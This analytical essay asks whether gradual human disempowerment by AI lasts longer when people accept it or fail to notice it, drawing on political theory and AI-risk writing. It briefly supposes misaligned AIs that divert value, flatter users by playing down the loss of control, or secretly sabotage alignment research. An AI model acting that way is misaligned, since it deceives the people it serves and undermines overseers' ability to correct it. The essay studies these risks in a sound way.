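# Is loss of control to AI harder to reverse when people accept it or do not notice it?

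## What it means to lose control by force, by consent or without noticing

Human disempowerment occurs when people lose the ability to command resources or to influence the outcomes that shape their lives and their society. It can happen to a household, a nation or everyone alive. Conquest and dictatorship are the familiar causes, but people also hand over power willingly, and sometimes they lose it gradually while elections, markets and courts carry on as usual. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in disempowerment because AI systems now do work and make decisions that used to require people, and some of them expect this transfer to go much further.

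People who lose power by force usually resent it, and some organise to win it back. If people accept a loss or never notice it, perhaps nobody organises, so the loss may last longer. Whether it does is disputed. Settling the dispute requires names for the different kinds of loss and a way to measure how long a loss lasts.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes people as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It argues that AI could disempower humanity in small steps, without a sudden takeover, and describes a milder and a more extreme version of the result.

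In relative disempowerment, people lose influence while their living standards hold or rise. If human spending doubled over some decades while the whole economy grew twentyfold, people would be twice as rich, but their share of the economy would fall to a tenth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues expect such a period to look prosperous, which could make the loss of influence hard to notice. They see the same pattern in government and culture. A state that runs on AI might have less crime and better services, and its citizens might still vote, while politicians turn to AI systems to learn what to enact and even what the law is. For culture, they draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

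Absolute disempowerment also threatens basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, leaving them unable to afford necessities even in an economy that is rich by standard measures. A state that no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes might take away their basic freedoms.

Much writing on AI uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for a situation in which operators can no longer constrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) separates this from losing control of the things people care about, such as a reliable supply of food. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, since disruption alone may be enough. Control also comes in levels, and someone can give it up at a low level while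 keeping it at a higher one, as when a company director stops approving invoices but still controls the company.

Loss of control also varies in scale. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots in practice, examines "situational" disempowerment, which affects individuals when they interact with a chatbot. It treats the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* as a more permanent and structural form. It also distinguishes situational disempowerment from deference, since a person can follow a chatbot's advice without being disempowered.

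### Four kinds of loss

"Relative" and "absolute" describe what people have lost, but not what they know about the loss or what they want. Any argument about organising to reverse the loss depends on both. This section distinguishes four cases, with an example of each set in the same apartment building.

In a *coerced* loss of control, people know they lack control, object, and face force or threats if they resist. In an apartment building, for example, the landlord might evict any tenant who calls a meeting. In an *accepted* loss, people know they lack control and go along with it, from habit, resignation or a sense that the bargain is fair. The residents know that a management company decides everything, assume this is how buildings work, and pay their bills. In a *preferred* loss, people know they lack control and would choose the arrangement over having control back. Someone proposes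 a residents' committee, and the residents vote it down because they don't want to spend their evenings managing the building. In an *unnoticed* loss, people believe they still have control, or have never considered that they lack it. The residents vote on a budget every year, unaware that a contract has already committed the money.

All of these occur together in real populations. Some residents may prefer the company, others may put up with it, and a few may not know it exists. People also move from one kind to another, and those who first obeyed because of threats can come to obey out of habit within a generation.

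A loss of control is "endorsed" if people know about it and approve of it. This includes preferred loss, and accepted loss when people judge the bargain fair. It does not include resignation, because a resigned person would take control back if it were offered.

An endorsed loss of control and an unnoticed one look much the same from outside, because nobody protests. Publishing the facts can reveal the difference. People who endorse the arrangement already knew the facts and still approve, but people who were content only because they didn't know may change their minds. Residents who learn about the contract might dismiss the company at the next meeting, or they might do nothing, which would turn an unnoticed loss into an accepted one. Silence in an uninformed population is therefore weak evidence of consent. Even informed approval is open to doubt, because people's wants can shrink to fit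 what they can get, which philosophers call adaptive preference.

Disclosure can also come too late to help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that in armed forces, human control may decrease so subtly that nobody notices before people have ceded their authority. Commanders who found out then might object strongly but have no means left to act on their objection.

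### Ord's three dystopias

The philosopher Toby Ord sorts whole civilisations in a similar way. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) lists three ways humanity could lose its long-term potential: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", described as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". He divides these dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. The entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each type.

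An *undesired* dystopia is one that nobody living in it wants. The entry's example, borrowed from the writer Scott Alexander, is a society where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. The system endures because no one can safely be the first to disobey. An *enforced* dystopia is one that some people want and impose on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or, arguably, in North Korea. A *desired* dystopia is one that most of its people want. The example here, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a technologically advanced society that has handed all its activity to digital minds that lack consciousness. Its inhabitants might insist that their lives are worth living, although on many theories of welfare there would be no one there whose life could go well or badly.

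Ord's types only partly match the four kinds of loss. In enforced dystopias, most people are coerced, while the rulers prefer the arrangement. The electric-shock society is also coercive, but the victims do all the coercing. Desired dystopias correspond to preferred loss. Unnoticed loss has no category of its own, because Ord sorts by desire and does not address in this division whether people understand what they desire.

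The EA Forum entry defines a "dystopia" as a civilisation without most of the value it could have had. The people in it need not be miserable, and whether a world qualifies depends on one's moral theory. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might use the word for a world where everyone permanently enjoyed the life of today's most privileged people, if a far happier world had been possible.

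### Durability as a yearly rate

Official definitions of AI loss of control differ on whether the loss has to last. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares several. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models does not imply that the loss is lasting, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear path to regaining control. The *Playbook* itself scores scenarios separately on severity (how many people an event harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). It leaves out human disempowerment because it is so uncertain, but the same distinction applies there, since a mild regime may last longer than a brutal one.

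A simple measure of persistence is the reversal rate, the chance per year that people regain a lost power. The lower the rate, the more durable the loss. If the rate *r* stays the same from year to year, the chance that the loss is still in place after *t* years is roughly e^(−*rt*). Setting this equal to one half and solving for *t* gives the half-life:

half-life = ln 2 / *r* ≈ 0.693 / *r*

If a loss of control has a 1% chance of being reversed each year, its half-life is about 69 years. Out of a hundred such losses, about thirteen would still stand after two centuries. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains the same conversion for a different purpose. If the world has a 0.2% chance each year of changing so much that past trends stop applying, there is about a 50% chance that it will still look mostly like today's in 350 years.

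A long half-life does not make something permanent. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) worked out the conditions under which anything, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, could survive forever. If the yearly chance of ending is fixed, however small, the chance of lasting forever is zero. It can be above zero only if the yearly risk keeps shrinking quickly towards zero.

The same mathematics applies to an arrangement that keeps people out of power. In an invented example, the chance of reversal starts at 2% a year. If that rate never changes, the arrangement has a half-life of about 35 years and is certain to end eventually. But the rate might instead fall by about a tenth each year, perhaps because the people who remember how to govern themselves are dying off. In the formula Eubanks derives, the total risk of reversal then equals only ten years at the starting rate, so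 the chance that the arrangement never ends is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%. The arrangement is equally easy to reverse in the first year in both cases, so measuring the reversal rate only in that year would not distinguish them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reserves "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost meaningful influence and have also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. A claim of permanence therefore needs evidence of why people would remain unable to recover, beyond the fact that they had not recovered by a particular date.

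*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes the premise that permanently and unintentionally disempowering nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures still open to civilisation. The word "permanently" matters because a century of disempowerment followed by recovery could be dreadful without meeting that standard.

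### Three steps to reversal

To take back a lost power deliberately, people must notice the loss, want it undone and succeed in undoing it. The reversal rate is therefore the chance that the loss is a live public issue in a given year, multiplied by the chance that, if it is, a group able to act together wants it reversed, and by the chance that, if this group tries, it succeeds within the year. The figures below are invented and only show how these chances combine.

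| Invented case | Notice | Want it undone | Succeed | Reversal rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.8% | about 39 years |
| Endorsed, fairly hard to reverse | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6% | about 116 years |
| Endorsed, easy to reverse | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4% | about 29 years |

In the coerced case, everybody sees the loss of control and nearly everybody hates it, but the regime is armed, and an attempt to regain control succeeds in one year out of fifty. In the first endorsed case, an attempt is ten times as likely to succeed because nobody uses force to stop it. But attempts are so rare that the loss lasts three times as long. This is the intuition behind the claim that power lasts longest when people accept it.

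The last row changes only the chance of success, raising it to 0.8, which makes the endorsed loss the least durable of the three. With these figures, it is less durable than the coerced one whenever that chance is above 0.6. So a loss that people don't currently want to reverse may not last long if reversal would be easy once they wanted it. The residents who voted down a committee can vote one in next year. If they have since signed away the right to hold meetings, they are in a much worse position, even though they are just as content.

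People who endorse a loss know about it by definition, so one could argue for a 1.0 in the noticing column there as well. The value is 0.3 because a settled arrangement drops out of public discussion, even when everyone could describe it if asked. With 1.0 instead, the harder endorsed case has a reversal rate of 2% and a half-life of about 35 years, slightly shorter than that of the coerced loss. In this example, then, the extra durability depends on people both approving of the arrangement and no longer thinking about it.

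The product also leaves out unplanned reversals, such as those caused by wars, bankruptcies and technical failures. The philosopher Christian Tarsney allows for a similar possibility in his work on whether present actions can affect the far future. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of that work uses his term "exogenous nullifying events" for outside shocks that threaten a difference someone has made to the world and hoped would last. If we add an invented 1% a year for such shocks to the first two rows of the table, the half-lives drop to about 25 and 43 years, so the endorsed loss now lasts less than twice as long as the coerced one. This assumes that a shock returns power to the people who lost it, but it might instead put them under someone else's control.

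When people accept a loss of control, the chance that an attempt to reverse it would succeed is the hardest of the three chances to estimate. Historians could calculate a success rate for rebellions against coercive regimes from the record of past ones, but people who are content rarely rebel, so there are few cases to count.

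## The case that accepted loss of control lasts longer

Political writers have tried for almost five centuries to explain why people submit to being ruled. Their explanations are the main support for the view that power lasts longest when people accept it. Several recent papers on AI rely on similar reasoning.

### Custom, opinion and gentle rule

Around 1548 Étienne de La Boétie, a French student, asked in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why whole nations obey a single tyrant. He told the tyrant's subjects, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed" (Harry Kurz's 1942 translation). La Boétie argued that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands and depends on his subjects to spy and fight for him, so he would fall if they stopped, without anyone having to strike him.

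La Boétie argues that people keep serving a tyrant mainly out of custom. The first generation submits to force, but its children obey willingly because they have known nothing else. Rulers also provide distractions. When the Lydians revolted against Cyrus of Persia, he opened brothels, taverns and public games in their capital instead of stationing an army there, and according to La Boétie he never had to use force against them again. A few people always still want freedom, but they cannot speak openly, so they do not know about one another. Many others profit from the tyranny. Half a dozen favourites surround the tyrant, six hundred people live off the favourites and six thousand live off the six hundred, until almost as many people see an advantage in tyranny as would welcome liberty.

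La Boétie's evidence is mostly stories from ancient authors, and his two main claims have opposite implications for how long servitude lasts. He claims that custom stops people wanting freedom, which would mean they rarely try to regain it. He also claims that a tyrant falls as soon as people stop obeying, which would mean almost every attempt succeeds. His remark that lovers of freedom are isolated from each other partly reconciles these claims, because a tyrant can punish anyone who disobeys alone, and isolated people cannot organize to disobey together.

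The Scottish philosopher David Hume applied the same thought to every government in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He argued that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a sultan who drove his subjects like animals had to persuade his guards to follow him. A ruler cannot rely on fear alone, because he can physically threaten only the few people near him. Everyone else fears him because they expect others to obey.

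Hume thought people support a government partly because they believe it serves their interests as well as any other they could easily set up, and partly because they believe their rulers have a right to rule. He thought the second belief strengthens as a government gets older: "Antiquity always begets the opinion of right." If Hume is correct, the chance that an accepted arrangement is reversed in any given year should fall as the arrangement ages. But he does not estimate how quickly the belief strengthens, so his essay cannot show whether that chance would fall fast enough for the arrangement to last forever.

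In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), the French writer Alexis de Tocqueville worried about a benevolent government whose power would be "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would keep people safe, supply their needs and manage their affairs, and they would remain like children all their lives.

Tocqueville thought that small rules would do the most damage, because they annoy everybody daily, whereas control over great matters affects most people only occasionally. The annoyance is never enough to start a revolt, and people gradually stop using their own judgement. Elections can continue throughout. Voters "shake off their state of dependence just long enough to select their master", and console themselves with the thought that they chose him. Tocqueville expected that people who no longer managed anything themselves would eventually become incapable of choosing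 good rulers.

Tocqueville did not expect such a system to last, however. He called a constitution that is republican at the top and absolute everywhere else "a short-lived monster". He thought corrupt rulers and inept voters would soon ruin it, and the nation would then either create freer institutions or submit to a single master. His argument therefore better supports the claim that people can lose the habit of self-government than the claim that a comfortable arrangement lasts.

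### Power over what people want

The sociologist Steven Lukes asked how to recognise power when nobody is resisting it, a question these earlier writers left open. In *Power*, Lukes (2005) distinguishes three forms of power, which the apartment building from the previous section can illustrate. The management company might win an open dispute and raise the service charge despite the residents' objections. It might keep the charge off the agenda, so that residents complain to one another but cannot discuss it at a meeting. Or it might influence what residents want and think possible, so that they never form the complaint. Lukes regards this last form as the supreme exercise of power, and believes power is most effective when it is hardest to observe.

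People whose wants have changed in this way may accept their position because they think it is natural and unchangeable, believe it is good for them, or cannot imagine an alternative. They have no grievance, so they have no reason to join a movement.

A contented population looks the same whether or not anyone has shaped its wants, which makes this kind of influence hard to detect. Lukes responds that claims about people's real interests must rest on hypotheses that evidence could refute. A blog commentary, *Lukes on power* (2010), also criticizes the book for containing very little on how anyone acquires such influence. That is a serious gap for judging durability, because wants that depend on constant advertising might fade within months once the advertising stops, whereas wants that parents teach their children might last for centuries.

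People also stay quiet for different reasons. Lukes reproduces the sociologist Charles Tilly's list of possible reasons why subordinate groups comply. They may be resisting in secret, getting enough in return, or gaining esteem from the system that exploits them. They may also fail to recognise their own interests, face force, or lack the means to rebel. Lukes agrees with Tilly that all of these play a part. But people who stay quiet because rebellion is too dangerous are coerced, so their silence is not evidence for the power of acceptance.

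Floyd Hunter's 1953 study of an American city of half a million people, which Lukes quotes, found that people did not contest minor decisions and that their habit of going along carried over to major ones, much as Tocqueville had feared. However, Hunter also reported that the city's leaders used intimidation, threats and, in extreme cases, violence against less powerful people, so some of what looked like habit may have been fear.

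### The argument in six steps

Together, these ideas suggest the following argument:

1. People deliberately regain a lost power only if there is a constituency for reversal, a group that sees the loss, wants it undone and can act together.
2. Coercion helps to create such a group, because it gives people a grievance and someone to blame. It is also costly for the rulers, who must pay, arm and trust their enforcers for as long as it lasts.
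3. Acceptance creates no such group and needs few enforcers. It can also create defenders, whose income, status or beliefs depend on the arrangement.
4. Children grow up with the arrangement and think it normal, so fewer people want it reversed as the older generations die.
5. When people do try to reverse an accepted loss, their success rate is not high enough to make up for how rarely they try.
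6. An accepted loss therefore has a lower reversal rate than a coerced one, and the rate falls over time.

None of the four writers states step 5, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. La Boétie comes close to denying it, since he thinks a people that stops obeying is free at once. Its best support is Tocqueville's claim that dependent people lose the ability to govern themselves. If he is right, such people might easily dismiss their rulers and then be unable to run anything.

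Step 4 causes a different problem because it also applies to coerced losses. In La Boétie's account, a conquest that survives for a generation becomes accepted. Old regimes will therefore tend to be more accepted than new ones, even if acceptance does nothing to prolong them. A historian who found that accepted regimes were older than hated ones would not have shown that acceptance made them last. To test that, the historian would have to compare accepted and hated regimes of the same age and see which ended sooner.

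### What should end each kind of loss

If the argument is right, different kinds of loss of control should end for different reasons. The table shows these predictions, with accepted losses grouped by why people go along with them.

| Kind of loss | What keeps it in place | What should end it | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerced | Fear of punishment | Weaker force, as when guards defect or their pay runs out | Disclosure, because people already know |
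| Accepted as a fair bargain | The benefits people receive | Failed delivery, as when the benefits stop | Weaker force |
| Accepted from habit or resignation | A belief that nothing else is possible | A visible alternative, such as a neighbouring country that governs itself | Disclosure |
| Preferred | People like it better than having control | A visible alternative they like more, or failed delivery | Weaker force |
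| Unnoticed | People do not know they lack control | Disclosure | Weaker force |

These predictions make it possible to check afterwards what kind of loss people suffered. If people who seemed content rise up in the week the soldiers leave, they were probably afraid, but if they carry on as before, their acceptance was probably real.

Acceptance can also be conditional. Lukes discusses the political scientist Adam Przeworski, who argues that workers consent to capitalism only while they can expect to improve their material conditions within it, and that a crisis may follow if they no longer can. On this view, an arrangement that people accept as a fair bargain lasts only as long as it provides the benefits they expect. A very productive economy might rarely fail to provide them, so the arrangement could still last a long time.

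### How AI could supply the missing steps

In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, wages shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, but people stay prosperous because they still receive money from investments, redistribution or a basic income. If they had accepted losing control in exchange for prosperity, the economy would not fail in a way that ended that bargain, and prosperity may hide the shift in power.

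Such a transition would also have defenders (step 3). Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies already have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and that some people are trying to reduce the stigma of intimate relationships with AI. As the companies grow richer, they could spend more to shape policy and public opinion. The paper cites the tobacco industry as a precedent, since it spent decades influencing both.

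Generational change (step 4) could work through culture, which helps shape what people want. If AI systems provided most of the stories, lessons and companionship children grew up with, those children might have different ideas about how much control people should have.

Finally, people might lose the means to take control back (step 5). States have depended on their citizens for taxes, labour and soldiers, which gives strikes and protests much of their force. Kulveit and colleagues expect that dependence to weaken if AI systems generate the revenue and do the work of the police and the army. They compare the result with rentier states, which fund themselves from income such as oil money. Supporting everyone from taxes on AI could make matters worse, because it would give the government economic leverage over the people who received the money.

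This last mechanism would disempower people even if everyone objected, so it does not show that acceptance makes a loss last longer. The mechanism might even narrow the difference between coerced and accepted losses. Hume's despot had to persuade his guards, but a ruler with reliable machine soldiers would not, so coercion would lose one of its main weaknesses (step 2). Acceptance would then matter mostly early on, while governments and companies still need people and refusing still has some effect.

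Even people who could see the evidence might reject it. Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, describes how this could happen in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He is sceptical of the idea overall but makes the best case for it that he can. In his scenario, around twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries are competing. The AIs that give their users an advantage are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people do not share, although they do not try to seize power. Anyone who wants to keep up must use AIs that divert more than 99% of the value they produce to other ends and leave their users a little.

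People like to feel that their actions make sense, so they adopt beliefs that justify them. Some decide that AI systems deserve to pursue their own projects, or that AI should succeed humanity, and others say they do not care what happens in twenty years. Most choose AIs that play down the loss of control, and they take warnings as attacks on their status. Developers gradually stop offering AIs that are truthful about certain subjects, because truthful answers make the developers look bad. The shrinking minority who still want the truth tend to start fewer AI companies, and those who do compete change their beliefs to fit what they are doing.

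Disclosing the evidence does not help in this scenario, because it is already public and most people dismiss it. Their approval would not count as endorsement in the sense used here, since they deny the facts about what they have given up. But their approval would be just as effective at preventing public support for reversal from forming.

Davidson considers the scenario coherent but thinks cultural change on this scale is unlikely. He writes that cultures often change radically because older generations die, and he does not expect that to happen here. Elsewhere in the same notes, he assumes that people will have long lifespans. This directly challenges step 4, which depends on children replacing parents who remember something different. If the people who once ran their own societies live for centuries, they can keep describing what it was like, though the people who approved the handover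 would live just as long.

He also suggests in his notes that human consumers could keep culture in check, because they would have the money and AI systems would have to appeal to them. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied under the post that culture largely determines what consumers want. If so, people could remain rich and free to choose while AI systems shaped their preferences. This is close to Lukes's third form of power, although nobody has to intend the result.

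People might also grow attached to their dependence by losing skills. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) propose that handing tasks to AI erodes a person's ability to do them, and that this ability declines little at first but drops sharply after some threshold. They call the final state "preference inversion", which requires three conditions at once: the person prefers to keep delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss. An accountant who lets an AI prepare tax returns but could still prepare them well is only delegating, and so is one who has lost the skill but knows it.

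Margondai and colleagues add that a population in this state might not want to recover what it had lost, which would turn a design problem into a political one. That would support both step 3 and step 5, because few people would ask for control and few could use it if they got it.

This theory has not yet been tested. The paper cites evidence that skills decline, including a study in which doctors detected fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without AI after several months of exposure to AI assistance. However, that study measured what the doctors could do, not whether they had come to prefer depending on AI. Margondai and colleagues suggest following matched groups with and without AI help over a long period and regularly testing each person unaided. They would give up the idea of a threshold if performance declined in a straight line, with no sudden drop.

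They also accept that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so even the final state may not be permanent. It is also uncertain whether what happens to individuals would happen to a whole society. A country does not need everyone to know how to run a power grid or draft a law, and a few thousand people who still know how could teach others.

### Which steps are empirical

Step 1 is true almost by definition, and the conclusion follows from the other steps. Steps 2 to 5 are empirical claims, and any of them could be false.

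Repression might frighten people out of organising instead of giving them a reason to (step 2). Historians can examine this by comparing harsh regimes with milder ones. To learn whether acceptance leaves no opposition (step 3), researchers would have to find out what people who don't object publicly say in private. They could study inheritance (step 4) by comparing the attitudes of parents and children who live under the same arrangement. The few recorded attempts to reverse accepted losses may give a misleading success rate (step 5), because people probably tried where they expected to win.

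For AI, evidence on step 4 will take decades to collect, because the first children to grow up with capable chatbots are still at school.

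## The case that acceptance breaks down or can be undone

Critics can challenge the six-step argument mainly by doubting that people who seem to accept a loss of control really do (step 3), or by arguing that an accepted loss is easier to undo than step 5 assumes.

### Deference as a performance

In the late 1970s the political scientist James C. Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village, where he noticed that poor villagers spoke respectfully to their rich neighbours but quite differently about them in private. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he argued that slaves, serfs and members of lower castes have done the same. He called what subordinates and superiors say openly to each other the "public transcript", and what each group says out of the other's hearing a "hidden transcript".

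One of his examples comes from Mary Livermore, a governess from New England who worked on a Virginia plantation before the American Civil War. An enslaved cook named Aggy, normally quiet and deferential, said nothing when her master beat her daughter. After he left, she told Livermore that she was waiting for the day when white people's blood would be shed in return. Her master had probably never heard her say anything like this.

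If people are only pretending to accept a regime, their compliance can end abruptly when someone says in public what others have been saying at home. In 1988 the Chilean opposition politician Ricardo Lagos went on live television and accused the dictator Augusto Pinochet of wanting more years of torture and killing. The political scientist James Scott thought the broadcast was so powerful because thousands of Chileans had already said similar things in private. Pinochet lost a referendum on his rule later that year. The economist Timur Kuran has modelled how hidden opposition can surface this suddenly.

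Scott argued against the idea, which Lukes defends, that power shapes what people want. He distinguished two versions of this idea. In "thick" false consciousness, subordinates believe in the values that justify their position. In "thin" false consciousness, they only conclude that their position is inevitable. The thick version resembles preferred loss, and the thin version resembles acceptance from resignation.

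Scott thought the thin version, in which people submit because they believe that nothing can change, was plausible but wrong. Peasants who had never seen a different kind of society could imagine one, and they told stories and held carnivals in which servants ruled their masters. They also joined many hopeless revolts, which suggests they believed change was possible.

He allowed that the thick version might be true under two rare conditions. Subordinates might sincerely support a hierarchy if they expected to rise within it, as young people do in societies where elders rule. They might also come to believe in it if they were so completely isolated and watched that they never spoke freely to each other. AI could make the second condition more common if people confided mainly in chatbots that a government or company could monitor.

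Lukes replied that hidden resistance in some settings does not show that compliance is tactical everywhere. Most of Scott's cases involve people whom a master or landlord could punish for answering back. They lost control through coercion, so their anger shows that observers overestimate how many people accept their position, but not that sincere acceptance is fragile. A resident who likes the management company and has nothing to fear from it may say the same things about it in private as in public.

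Hidden dissent can also last a long time without changing anything. Enslaved people in the Americas resented slavery for more than three centuries before the last countries there abolished it.

### Withdrawing cooperation

Another American political scientist, Gene Sharp, argued that rulers are vulnerable whatever their subjects privately think. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he divided a ruler's power into sources such as authority, labour, expertise, property and the ability to punish, all of which other people supply. Civil servants collect the taxes, engineers run the power stations and soldiers carry out the punishments, and a ruler weakens as they stop. La Boétie had made much the same claim, but Sharp turned it into a method, listing 198 ways to protest or refuse cooperation, from mock funerals to general strikes.

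Political scientist Erica Chenoweth at first expected to show that violence works better than nonviolence. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), a workshop led Chenoweth to consider testing the question, which nobody had done systematically. Chenoweth and Maria J. Stephan spent two years collecting data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or liberate a territory. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had clearly contributed to the result.

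Chenoweth and Stephan (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, reported that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns they studied succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argue that nonviolent campaigns attract more active supporters and are more likely to make soldiers and officials change sides, while armed campaigns give the government an excuse to retaliate.

Chenoweth and Stephan's case studies show how much depends on whether soldiers stay loyal. In the Philippines in 1986, part of the army defected, other units refused to attack the crowds protecting the defectors, and President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country. In Burma two years later, the army stayed loyal and shot protesters, and the military kept power. Their 2011 book, which has the same title as the article, describes mass participation as a way to cut regimes off from their main sources of power.

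These figures give a rough success rate for attempts at reversal, which step 5 depends on. They apply to whole campaigns, which can last for years. If a typical campaign took three years, a 53% success rate would mean roughly a 22% chance of success each year. In the invented table in the first section, an endorsed loss was less durable than the coerced one only if an attempt had more than a 60% chance of succeeding within a year, so a 22% chance would not make up for how rarely contented people try to reverse a loss.

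That comparison is rough, because many of the governments in the data were willing to use force, and an arrangement that relies on consent might be easier to overturn. The data also include only movements that had already attracted many people, so they cannot show how often people who accept their position start a movement.

Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that about 65% of them succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34% after 2010. Chenoweth partly attributes the decline to recent movements relying too much on street demonstrations and neglecting strikes and other mass noncooperation, which put more pressure on a government.

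If AI replaces the workers who can strike and the soldiers who can refuse orders, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, it could weaken that pressure much further.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He believes Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because free, property-owning people made those states richer. He thinks that once this stops being true, states that let people participate meaningfully may be at a disadvantage against states that do not.

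However, Duvenaud does not expect people to accept this quietly. He thinks that if a government payment were their only income, many would become almost full-time activists, because they could only get ahead by lobbying for a bigger payment. This contradicts step 3, which says that acceptance leaves nobody with a reason to organise. But these activists would be demanding money and might not ask for control. Duvenaud also expects the constant pressure to make politics so unstable that people eventually lose their influence over the government anyway.

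Sharp's theory had a related weakness long before AI. The Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung argued that nonviolence works poorly for people their rulers do not need. Such people have to win over others whose cooperation the rulers do need, often through a chain of intermediaries closer to those in power.

### Reversal by outsiders, minorities and elites

The campaign against British slavery worked partly in this way. In May 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in a London printing shop and formed a committee to abolish the slave trade. In *Bury the Chains* (2005), Adam Hochschild describes how unlikely their success seemed in a country where most people took slavery for granted. Within five years, about 390,000 people had signed petitions against the trade. Parliament banned it in 1807 and passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

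Few of these petitioners had ever been enslaved. Enslaved people had never accepted slavery, and tens of thousands of them joined an uprising in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 that increased the pressure on Parliament. The free British public had accepted slavery and then turned against it. Their opposition would have left slavery open to attack even if enslaved people had been as contented as their owners claimed. Step 1 of the six-step argument requires some group to want a loss reversed, but that group need not include the people who suffered it.

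A minority might be able to do the same against a handover to AI. A commenter on Tom Davidson's post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* imagines that groups who want people to stay in charge pay for 1% of the AIs that produce culture, while their opponents pay for the other 99%. The commenter thinks AI could make engaging material so cheap to produce that both sides would hold people's attention about equally well. People could then choose the message they preferred, and the smaller group might win.

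Davidson is less hopeful about the truth-seeking minority in his scenario. They might use AI to preserve their share of the world's wealth, but he suggests that this share could be below 1%. If people voted on what to do with the resources of space, this minority would lose. The British abolitionists were also few at first, but they could appeal to a parliament that could change the law and had a navy to enforce it.

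If every country handed control to AI and came to depend on it in the same way, there would also be no independent society left to object or to provide an example of something better. Britain could abolish slavery in its colonies because the British public lived outside the system it was judging. Countries that handed over control more slowly could play this outside role for a while, provided they stayed strong enough to resist pressure to catch up.

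Davidson doubts that the leaders of the most powerful countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power. He argues that they could demand truthful AI advice and are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that if AI reliably does what people want, the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. But leaders who kept AI from taking their power would not necessarily share it with anyone else.

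A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author, replying to Davidson, questioned whether formal power would remain real power. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who began collecting customs around the thirteenth century. Medieval kings had a large say in those taxes and could spend the money, but today's king has almost none of that power. The co-author expects AI systems inside a government to serve the institution, while the people nominally in charge might only approve what the systems decide.

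Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew what had happened to others. The commenter concluded that AI would have to take some countries by force before the rest surrendered peacefully. But this history is also evidence against relying on elites to keep control, because both kings noticed that they were losing power and had strong reasons to resist, yet still could not keep it.

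### Time to respond and truthful advisers

Davidson argues that people would understand a gradual loss of control much better once it had begun, and could use powerful AI to help them respond. An AI takeover or a coup, by contrast, might be obvious only when it was too late to stop, and the people or machines behind it would resist. He therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss until later. He adds that if the loss threatened everyone's basic needs, everyone would have an extremely strong reason to fix it.

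Davidson's scenario also depends on AIs staying somewhat misaligned, and he thinks they might not. While control was being lost, millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans, could spend years working on alignment. He expects them either to make AIs much better aligned or to fail, perhaps because they are secretly sabotaging the work. Such sabotage would be the more familiar danger of AIs that seek power.

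The AIs could also warn people directly. A truthful adviser that forecasts well could tell a voter which proposal would weaken her influence, or a president that an arms race would probably end badly. This should be especially useful for reversing an unnoticed loss, because people would learn about it without having to investigate. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that such advisers are the biggest reason for hope, but he is not sure they would be enough.

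As in Davidson's scenario, though, people may choose AIs that do not warn them, or dismiss the warnings they get. An AI that did what its user wanted would not challenge a belief the user found comfortable. Davidson finds this less worrying than it sounds, because AIs will have to be truthful wherever people can check their answers, which may make them truthful in general. Companies that sell flattering AIs could also still use honest ones internally.

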